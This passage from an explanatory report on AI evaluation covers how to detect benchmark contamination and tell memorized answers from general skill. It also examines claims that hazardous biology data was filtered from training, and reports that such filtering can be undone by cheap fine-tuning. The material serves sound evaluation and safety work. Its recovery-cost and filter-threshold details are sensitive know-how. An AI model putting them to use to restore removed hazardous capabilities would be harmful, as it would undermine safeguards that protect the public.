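The effect of this kind of exposure on scores is less clear. Wang and colleagues found no significant benefit from including test questions in reinforcement learning, but their training runs were short. Developers of leading models train for much longer, so the benefit could be larger for their models.

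### Auditing commercial models with text alone

*Uncovering the Tells* tries to recover some of the information in token probabilities when the interface returns only text. The evaluator picks a position in a document and asks the model for the next token twice, once with only the preceding text and once with extracts from three similar documents added. If the model has not seen the document, the extracts often help it predict the next token. If it has memorized the document, they are more likely to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong.

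Only about 10% of positions change, so asking about every token would waste most of the queries. In each document, Lau and colleagues choose up to 16 positions where the preceding words also occur in the extracts. This takes at most 3,200 queries for a dataset of 100 documents.

On the 11 open models, the method separated whole datasets that were in the training data from those that weren't with an AUC of 0.95. With each model's threshold set on the other models, it detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. Six of those nine errors involved the same collection of recent patents. The method was much weaker on single documents, detecting 17% of the seen ones at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An evaluator could use it to check whether a model trained on a benchmark, but not to identify which questions the model saw.

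The method also passed a good test of whether its scores merely reflect differences between texts. Lau and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a set of mathematics problems, a set of programming problems, both or neither. The text classifier could always distinguish the two sets. The contamination scores were nearly equal when the model had been fine-tuned on both sets or neither. When it had been fine-tuned on only one, the scores differed widely, and that set always scored higher.

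The results on commercial models were much less encouraging. In about 93% of the responses without extracts, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied as assistants instead of continuing the document. The scores mostly measured when the models stopped behaving like assistants. Opus received the maximum score on a mathematics test because three predictions changed in one document.

DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 continued the text properly, but the method did not clearly separate old material from new. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 on Wikipedia, which it had almost certainly trained on, and 0.52 on problems from AIME 2026, which are newer than the model. One reason may be that strong models predict so much text correctly that few predictions change. The commercial audits cost at most $133 in total, so expense is no longer the main obstacle. Access may become an obstacle,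 because the method requires the evaluator to write the beginning of the model's response, and some providers no longer allow this for newer models.

### Tests written after the training data

Because exposure is so difficult to detect, evaluators often try to avoid it, for example by using questions written after the model's training cutoff. This works only if the content is new as well as the wording. Zhang and colleagues warn that a recent test may draw on old Wikipedia articles or on text that an AI system generated from older material.

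The evaluator also has to know the model's training cutoff. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 have no published cutoff, so Lau and colleagues could not be sure that even their 2026 texts were new to those models. When a cutoff is published, it may not cover post-training.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can suggest whether it saw the old ones in training, even without a precise cutoff date, as with GPT-4 and the Codeforces problems. The comparison is unreliable when the tests are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so if a model solves about half, its scores for two years have to differ by around 25 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. One year's problems may also be harder than the other's.

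An evaluator can assume that new questions are unseen only the first time they are used, since the next model may train on them. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, therefore add questions at regular intervals. Zhang and colleagues note that this costs money and makes progress hard to track, because a change in the score may come from the model or from the questions.

### Private tests and the people who hold them

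The other way to avoid exposure is to keep the questions secret, but how well this works depends on who has them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, an unpublished set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. It also owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. This became widely known only in January 2025, the month after OpenAI announced a high score for o3. Until then, readers could easily assume that no developer had seen the problems. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

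As a safeguard, Epoch set aside about 50 of the 300 problems and did not give OpenAI their solutions. If a model did much better on the other 250, that would suggest training on them. With so few held-out problems, only a large gap would be convincing. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the gap would have to exceed about 13 percentage points. Training on similar problems could also raise both scores and leave no gap.

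The dispute over OpenAI's access to FrontierMath shows that a "private" test can be hidden from the public but available to the company under test, so that outsiders have to rely on the company's word. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing who paid for a test, who owns it and who has seen which parts. The dispute does not show that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath.

Even an independent evaluator reveals its questions to the developer when it tests a model through the developer's interface. The developer doesn't see the evaluator's answers, but it could get its own from experts or a stronger model. Finding the test questions in a log of millions of ordinary queries would take some effort, unless the developer recognises the evaluator's account. A contract can require the developer to delete the questions, but the evaluator usually can't check that it did. For every model tested after the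 first, secrecy therefore depends on the developer keeping that promise. Evaluators could save some unused questions for each new model, but they would have to write many more.

Private testers can also have conflicts of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) discusses Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, including OpenAI and Cohere, and also ranks their models on private tests. Such a company could deliberately favour its customers, or the same people might write training examples and later judge the models' answers.

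To estimate the effect of shared preferences, Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for the staff of two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the same Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then both judged the two fine-tuned models' responses to 805 new requests. Claude preferred the Claude-trained model 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time. Neither fine-tuned model had seen the test requests, so keeping them secret would not have removed this bias.

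The simulation used AI systems in place of people, and its results apply to tests that depend on a judge's taste. A mathematics problem with one correct answer leaves little room for taste, though a company could still choose problems that suit its customers. Bansal and Maini did not observe the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. They propose separating training from evaluation and having evaluators declare their financial ties to developers.

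### What a negative result means

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model was trained on a dataset, and then a detection method finds no evidence that it was. The more often the method detects data that a model was trained on, the more the evaluator should lower that estimate. The table uses the detection and false-alarm rates that Lau and colleagues measured on open models.

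| Method | Needs token probabilities? | Seen datasets detected | Unseen datasets flagged | Chance of exposure after a positive | Chance of exposure after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | Yes | 12% | 6% | 69% | 48% |
| Asking the model to continue the text | No | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Comparing predictions with and without extracts | No | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

A negative result from Min-K% hardly changes the estimate. A negative result from the comparison with extracts reduces it to 10%, but only if the method works as well on the model in question as it did on the open models. The audits of DeepSeek and Kimi suggest that it does not. An evaluator can check this by also running the method on text that the model almost certainly trained on. If the method fails to detect that text, its failure to detect the test is not evidence that the model didn't train on the test.

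If the ordering test finds nothing on a model similar to the one Oren and colleagues trained, the pretraining data is unlikely to have contained ten or more ordered copies of the benchmark. It may still have contained one or two copies, reworded questions or the sources behind them. For a reasoning model, even a method that detected contamination before reinforcement learning may find nothing afterwards, while most of the gain in score from contamination remains.

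## How can memorized answers be told apart from general skill?

An evaluator who knows that a model trained on a test still doesn't know what the model learned from it. The model might have memorized the answers word for word, learned a method that works on new problems, or done one of several things in between. The table distinguishes these possibilities by which questions the model would answer correctly.

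| What the model has learned | Original question | Reworded | New numbers | New question, same test | Different test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the question and answer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The content of the question and answer | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A template for one kind of problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it fits the template | No |
| Skill in one test's style | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
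| Skill that carries over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "memorization" only for the top row, where the model reproduces text almost token for token and usually fails if the wording changes more than slightly. In everyday use, the word also covers the next row and sometimes the template.

Real models mix memorized answers with general skill. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes models edited so that they kept only 3–16% of their ability to recite memorized text. These models kept 66–74% of their original performance on mathematics with a lot of arithmetic and 74–86% on factual questions, but 95% or more on logical reasoning. Arithmetic therefore seems to depend partly on the same components as recitation, so a mathematics score may be a weaker measure of reasoning than people would expect.

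How far down the table a model has to be depends on the safety claim. A model that has only memorized a hazardous procedure can still pass it on to a novice, and a template may be enough to attack poorly maintained systems. But finding new kinds of flaws or doing research without supervision requires skill that carries over to new problems, because nobody can write the relevant practice questions in advance.

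### Training items that teach the answer in other words

A training item can prepare a model for a test question without sharing its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call an item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough for a model to solve the test question. They looked for semantic duplicates in the training data that the Allen Institute for AI publishes for its model Olmo 3. The search covered all the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

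Spiesberger and colleagues converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the training items closest to each test question. An AI judge then classified each of these items as a duplicate or not. Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the judge had wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but had missed up to 30% of one category of real duplicates, so the true figure for Codeforces is probably higher.

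The MBPP result is less worrying than the Codeforces figure. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write all the time. Any corpus with a lot of Python will contain such functions, and learning from them is a normal way to learn programming. Codeforces problems are written for competitions, so their solutions are less likely to be routine code, although the easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

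Developers' filters would have left nearly all of these duplicates in place. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filters Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5, and these removed 0.78% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.04% of the MBPP ones. All the methods the researchers tried, combined, removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. They also found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

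To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers split each test in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also ran a related test to see whether any improvement carried over. For MuSR, which asks questions about stories such as murder mysteries, the related test was another set of detective puzzles. They paired ZebraLogic with the science test ARC-Challenge, and MBPP with HumanEval. Where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table shows results for the kind that helped most on the duplicated half.

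| Test | Duplicates | Score before | After, duplicated half | After, other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
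| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 22 points on questions for which it had seen no duplicate. Training on texts that were merely similar to the test left its score between 65% and 69%, so familiarity with the subject does not explain the gain. On ZebraLogic, by contrast, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than 8 points.

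Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that the model gets better at the rest of the test but not at related tests. They have strong evidence for the improvement on the rest of the test, but much weaker evidence that it stops there, as they partly acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing would give about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge is a poor match because it tests science, not logic. On HumanEval, the best match of the three, the score rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP.

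The researchers also tried to reproduce a realistic amount of exposure. Of the 0.1% of training items closest to an MBPP exercise, 40% were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR questions, four for each question. After ten training passes, Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained on clean examples.

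Calling the rate "realistic" is generous, because it comes from beginners' Python exercises and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. For Olmo 3, the 11.4-point gap between the contaminated and clean models appeared only late in training, and more than half of it came from the clean model's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen results are more convincing because both clean models improved with training and the contaminated ones still finished well ahead.

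### Why success on unseen questions is not enough

Evaluators often treat a model's accuracy on unseen questions as the score it would have had without exposure to the test. In the MuSR experiment, a model trained on exact copies of half the questions scored 87.9% on those and 87.3% on the rest. The formula for inflation, S − a, subtracts accuracy on the unseen questions from the overall score, so it would put the inflation at 0.3 points, when the actual rise was about 22 points.

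The formula fails because questions in the same test share a format, kinds of clue and often the author or program that wrote them. Olmo 3 trained on worked reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 had written for the duplicated questions, and the gains were larger when a better model wrote the reasoning. Olmo 3 probably learned a procedure for solving this kind of mystery. That is a real ability, but it doesn't show that the model reasons better about evidence in general. A held-out portion of a test can therefore reveal that a model memorized particular questions, but not that it had a lot of practice in the test's style.

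Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field next to each benchmark, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. If a new model improves only on the benchmark, its skill is probably narrow. They also consider the objection that narrow skill may not matter in practice, because developers can try to cover every common task in training. This objection is partly right for dangerous capabilities, because a model that has practised one hazardous task can do that task, however narrow its skill, but an evaluator would be wrong to assume that it can do others.

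### Changing the questions

Evaluators can also alter a question and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. Suppose that in a well-known problem a shop buys 14 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 eggs break, leaving 163. If the evaluator changes the numbers to 16 boxes and 7 broken eggs, the right answer becomes 185, and a model that still answers 163 has almost certainly recalled the original. If the evaluator instead adds that three of the boxes are blue, a model that subtracts three is probably following a template that uses every number.

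Another check is to reword the problem without changing its meaning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that works out the answer should keep it when only the wording changes and revise it when the meaning changes. A model that relies on memory may do the reverse. Rewording alone is a weak check, though, because a model that has learned an item's content can pass it, as the exposed models in *LeakScale* did.

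In GSM-Symbolic, the best-known study of this kind, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI published GSM1k, a set of newly written problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored noticeably lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both.

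Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the GSM-Symbolic comparison on 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Their analysis accounts for the similarity among the 50 versions of each problem. If the original is easy, its versions will mostly be easy too, so the effective sample size is closer to 100, the number of original problems, than to 5,000. A change that isn't significant may still be real, since 100 problems are too few to detect a drop of a few points in one model. The fact that many models dropped together adds little evidence of a real effect, because they were all tested on the same problems, and any accidental difference between the old and new versions would affect them all.

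The reanalysis found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One small model, phi-2, did worse on the new versions when it did the arithmetic itself but not when it wrote a program to do it, so its trouble was with large numbers rather than reasoning. Learned patterns remained the best explanation for only two of the 20 models. All 20 were older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

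### Are altered questions simply harder?

A drop on altered questions is evidence of memorization only if the questions are no harder than the originals. Evaluators could check this with a comparison model that has never seen the originals. The part of the drop that memory might explain is then

(O − A) − (O′ − A′)

where O and A are the tested model's scores on the original and altered questions, and O′ and A′ are those of the comparison model. If the tested model falls from 90% to 80% and the comparison model from 85% to 79%, the alterations made the questions about 6 points harder and memory accounts for at most the other 4. The difficulty is finding a comparison model that has certainly not seen the questions and is otherwise similar. People who have not seen the test could take its place, at some expense.

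Evaluators who lack such a comparison can look at how the model fails. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) did this for cyber tests in *Capture the Flags*. They took 16 exercises, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode, and generated 23 altered versions of each program without changing what it does or how to break it. Nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted every version five times, and four of them did so again at a high reasoning setting.

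| Change to the program | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments together | 64.0% |
| All of these, with new names | 55.7% |
| Encrypted text and compressed code | 28.4% |

Changing the names made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on the original names to recognize the exercises. The larger drops probably aren't evidence of memorization. In 97.9% of the failures, the model used up its allowance of 200,000 tokens, and in only 1.1% it submitted wrong flags. With the four additions combined, the models also used their tools almost twice as often as on the originals. The altered programs took more work to read, so the objection about difficulty holds here.

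The failures are even some evidence that the models were not recalling answers. The edits did not change what the programs do, so the flags presumably stayed the same, and a model that remembered a flag could have submitted it without reading any code. But Honarvar and colleagues chose exercises that earlier models could already solve easily, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

Familiarity can also help a model that isn't recalling the answer, even when the familiar and unfamiliar questions are equally difficult. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about factual documents with questions of identical structure about invented ones. Accuracy on the invented versions was up to 15.7% lower, yet the models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake. They seem to have reasoned better about familiar material without copying from it, an effect that a search for copied answers alone would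 have missed and whose cause is unknown.

In *MatheMagic* (2025), by contrast, models did fall back on what they knew. The test changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model examples of the new rules, and counts answers that would be right under the ordinary ones. Even the larger models often gave such answers, which the paper describes as a barrier to genuine reasoning. But changing the rules also makes these errors harder to interpret, because people asked to calculate under strange rules would slip back into old habits too, even if they had not memorized the test.

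Altered questions can also be easier than the originals. Anthropic altered 100 CharXiv questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest series in a chart instead of the second-highest. Its model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored higher on the altered questions, as did Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic concluded that memorization had contributed little to its model's score. That is plausible, but because models from three companies all improved, the new questions were most likely slightly easier. If that raised scores by 5 points, it would have hidden a 3-point drop from memorized answers no longer helping.

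### Scoring answers for signs of recall

For programming tests, Anthropic examined the answers instead of changing the questions. It checked Mythos Preview's solutions to SWE-bench Verified, Pro, and Multilingual (which covers nine programming languages). A Claude model compared each solution with the reference fix and estimated the probability that Mythos Preview had recalled the fix. It treated word-for-word matches in code as a sign of recall where a programmer could have written the fix differently, and it treated matching distinctive comments the same way. It ignored similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. A separate rule flagged solutions that copied many of the reference's comments.

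Anthropic then removed every problem on which any attempt by any of the compared models looked memorized, and recalculated the scores. Since no single cutoff for the probability of memorization is obviously right, it repeated this across the whole range. At a cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of the problems in each test, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 13.1 points on Verified, 9.5 on Multilingual and 24.4 on Pro, so at least 6 points remained on each.

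This is good evidence that recited fixes do not explain the improvement over Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview still showed signs of recall, though. On one problem, it worked out, built and tested its own solution, then reproduced the reference solution's exact helper functions at the end. As Anthropic relaxed the filter and let suspicious problems back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized the answers to some hard problems that the older models could not solve.

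The method works best for the top row of the table, where the model repeats the text of an answer. If a model has memorized which file contains the error and what caused it, but writes the fix in its own style, the auditor will find little evidence of memorization. The method also cannot detect training on similar problems from the same software projects. Anthropic partly addresses this by pointing to similar gains on its internal programming tests, which it says are not in any training data, but outsiders cannot check those tests.

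Anthropic used a simpler check on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. It removed the model's tools and its opportunity to reason before answering. Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.9% under normal conditions. The model reached some of these correct answers through long deductions from what it knew, so Anthropic also looked only at responses of up to 5,000 tokens, of which 15.1% were correct. Anthropic considers this figure the better upper bound on memorization. However, the check would miss any answers that a model recalls only after some reasoning or when prompted by a search result.

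Testing a model on new problems avoids some of these uncertainties. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training cutoff, and the model scored 97.6% on it, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. The contest asks for proofs, so remembering a numerical answer would not help. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, but the third, from Google, found no problems in 58 of the 60 solutions. Mythos Preview could not have recalled the official solutions, but it is unclear how much its performance depended on practice with earlier olympiads.

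### What access to the training data adds

An investigator who has the training data can look for the source of an answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds the parts of a response from one of the institute's open models that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. A user can then check whether a correct answer was in the training data. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, since common phrases appear in many places. The tool would also miss text that says the same thing in different words.

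Influence studies try to measure the cause. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for each document would be impossibly expensive, so researchers use the approximation

influence of document z on answer y ≈ −∇log p(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the model's parameters affect its loss on the document, and ∇log p(y) describes how they affect the probability of the answer. H describes the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change. The influence is large and positive if learning from the document would move the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

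Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They compared factual questions with simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For factual questions, the most influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. The most influential documents for mathematics problems rarely contained the answer. Documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence the others, and many showed how to solve such problems, as a formula or as computer code.

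The finding by Ruis and colleagues is some of the most direct evidence that models can learn procedures from their data instead of storing answers. It does not establish that the skill carries over to other tests, because documents that explain how to calculate a slope would have the same influence on a model that had learned only a template for slope problems. Ruis and colleagues also searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed some documents that contained the answers.

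Cohere has not published its training data, so the study shows what developers could do with their own models. Outsiders can use some of these methods on closed models. Anyone who has a model's solutions and the public reference fixes can repeat Anthropic's comparison, and anyone can write altered questions. But outsiders can't search the training data for semantic duplicates, trace an answer to a document or estimate a document's influence. When a closed model does well on new questions in a familiar style, they can't measure how much training it had in that style.

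The results for Olmo 3 are a poor guide to how many semantic duplicates closed models have trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues expect the number to be higher, because the largest corpora are bigger than Olmo's and developers now deliberately generate rewordings of their training text. Their search also did not cover the most advanced reinforcement learning environments, which account for a growing share of training. They warn against holding the findings against Olmo 3, since they could find its duplicates only because its developer had published the training data.

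## How can a claim that hazardous data was filtered out be checked?

Hazardous knowledge is harder to find in training data than test questions are, because the developer has no complete list of what to look for. Facts that could help someone make a biological weapon appear in journal articles, textbooks and web pages, usually next to harmless material. The developer has to decide what counts as hazardous before it can search, so a statement that it "filtered" its data could describe deleting a few hundred documents or a tenth of the corpus.

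### Keywords, classifiers and thresholds

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter in unusual detail. The researchers, mainly from EleutherAI (a research group that builds open models) and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to train language models with little knowledge of "biothreat proxy" topics, which are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon maker would need to know.

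The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology and kept 6,178 of the terms as keywords. The list includes "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics". The filter first flags any document that contains at least two of these keywords. On a set of labelled documents, this step caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. It flagged 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining data.

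A classifier then reviews the suspicious documents. This small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, estimates the probability that each part of a document is hazardous. If any part scores above a chosen threshold, the filter deletes the document. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, or about 1%, and the filter deleted 4.96% of the documents in the last part of the training data. At a threshold of 0.5, it deleted 2.02%. Two developers could therefore truthfully report using the same classifier even if one had removed more than twice as many documents as the other.

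Building and running both filtering stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, so computation is a poor reason not to filter this way.

### Statements about released models

Developers say much less about the models they release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation from August 2025, the company filtered the pretraining data of these open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Halving a dataset is much weaker than removing its hazardous part, because the model can still learn from the remaining half.

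OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 is vaguer. OpenAI says it used "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce risks, and safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content. Its example is sexual material involving minors. A reader can't tell from this whether OpenAI also filtered out biology content.

O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributed to competition and fear of copyright claims (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

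Claims about biological models are more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi). It also reports that the developers of ESM3-open, a model trained on proteins, left out a large set of viral proteins. Biologists classify viruses by family and host, so an outsider can work out fairly well what such an exclusion should cover. ESM3's developers also found that filtering made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly worse on other proteins.

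*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, compares pairs of models trained from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues do not name any released Claude model trained on the filtered data, so the experiment shows that Anthropic could filter its data, but not that it did so for a given product.

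### The scores in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion were used in an "annealing" stage with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. Filtered and unfiltered models saw the same number of tokens.

The main test was the biology part of WMDP, which has a serious flaw. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly when shown only the answer options. The researchers dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868. They also made a completion test of 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the four options together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both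 tests.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords alone, throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords alone, then keywords and classifier in annealing | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Filtering brought the models down to chance on the completion test, but they stayed about 10 points above chance on multiple choice. That margin could come from hazardous knowledge that got past the filter, general biology knowledge, or skill at spotting likely answers. The completion result makes it less likely that the models have much hidden hazardous knowledge, but the two tests don't use exactly the same questions.

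The differences between the filters are too small to rank them. With 868 questions, chance can easily move a score by 2 or 3 points, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination. One filtered model gained 7 points on an unrelated test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the removal of virology papers is unlikely to explain that gain.

The unfiltered model was also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped adding training once it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and they never trained it to hold a conversation. Their result is strong evidence that filtering can prevent a small model from learning a body of facts, but weaker evidence about models that can plan experiments or troubleshoot laboratory work.

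### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Anyone who can change a model's parameters can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning their models on two passes through 24,453 dual-use biology papers, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Such safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

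Fine-tuning the filtered models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology did not change their scores, but the same training soon undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. An evaluator could use this difference to tell missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with the right papers could undo the effect of the *Deep Ignorance* filter by fine-tuning for under $100. They assume that the 17 hours on two processors reported by O'Brien and colleagues covered all four fine-tuning runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be about $170, which is still trivial. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much, but they expect the data to be the main obstacle, since producing the WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 and truly dangerous material would be harder to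 assemble.

For proteins, that obstacle largely disappears because the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, based on the design of the widely used protein model ESM-2, and left viral proteins out of some of the training sets. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case was restoring the largest model's ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins, which took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost $47 to $79.

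The largest filtered model also recovered when the researchers fine-tuned it only on harmless laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, making up 63% of its original deficit in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The encyclopedia experiment in *Deep Ignorance* does not rule out a similar recovery in language models, because its text had little to do with biology. Fine-tuning on harmless biology papers would have been a harder test of the filtering.

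### Do larger models change the picture?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, which stood in for a dangerous subject. They compared deleting whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. One reason to filter within documents is that models can learn from fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations in English pages.

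One study measured the effect of filtering as a loss of computing power. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When documents were deleted instead of tokens, the factor was about 30 rather than 7,000. Both factors grew with model size. In the protein study, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened at each step up in scale.

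Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to regain the lost knowledge in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but a larger share in Maiwald and colleagues' protein study. The amount of training text may explain the difference. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the original training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount.

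These trends come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit could reverse at some size, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. In their experiments, when they deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

### How much a good filter leaves behind

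Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of data and 0.01% of them, or 1 billion, are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous tokens leaves 50 million. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning average about 6,200 tokens, so the remainder would equal roughly 8,000 such papers. The model would learn less from this text than from 8,000 papers in a row, because it would be spread among trillions of other tokens, but the subject would still be present in the data.

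An auditor might try to check the filter by reading a random sample of the documents the developer kept. If a share p of those documents is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who reads 3,000 documents and finds nothing can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the hazardous share is below about 0.1%. But the hazardous share of the original data was only 0.01%, so the sample would have come back clean 74% of the time even if the developer had never run the filter.

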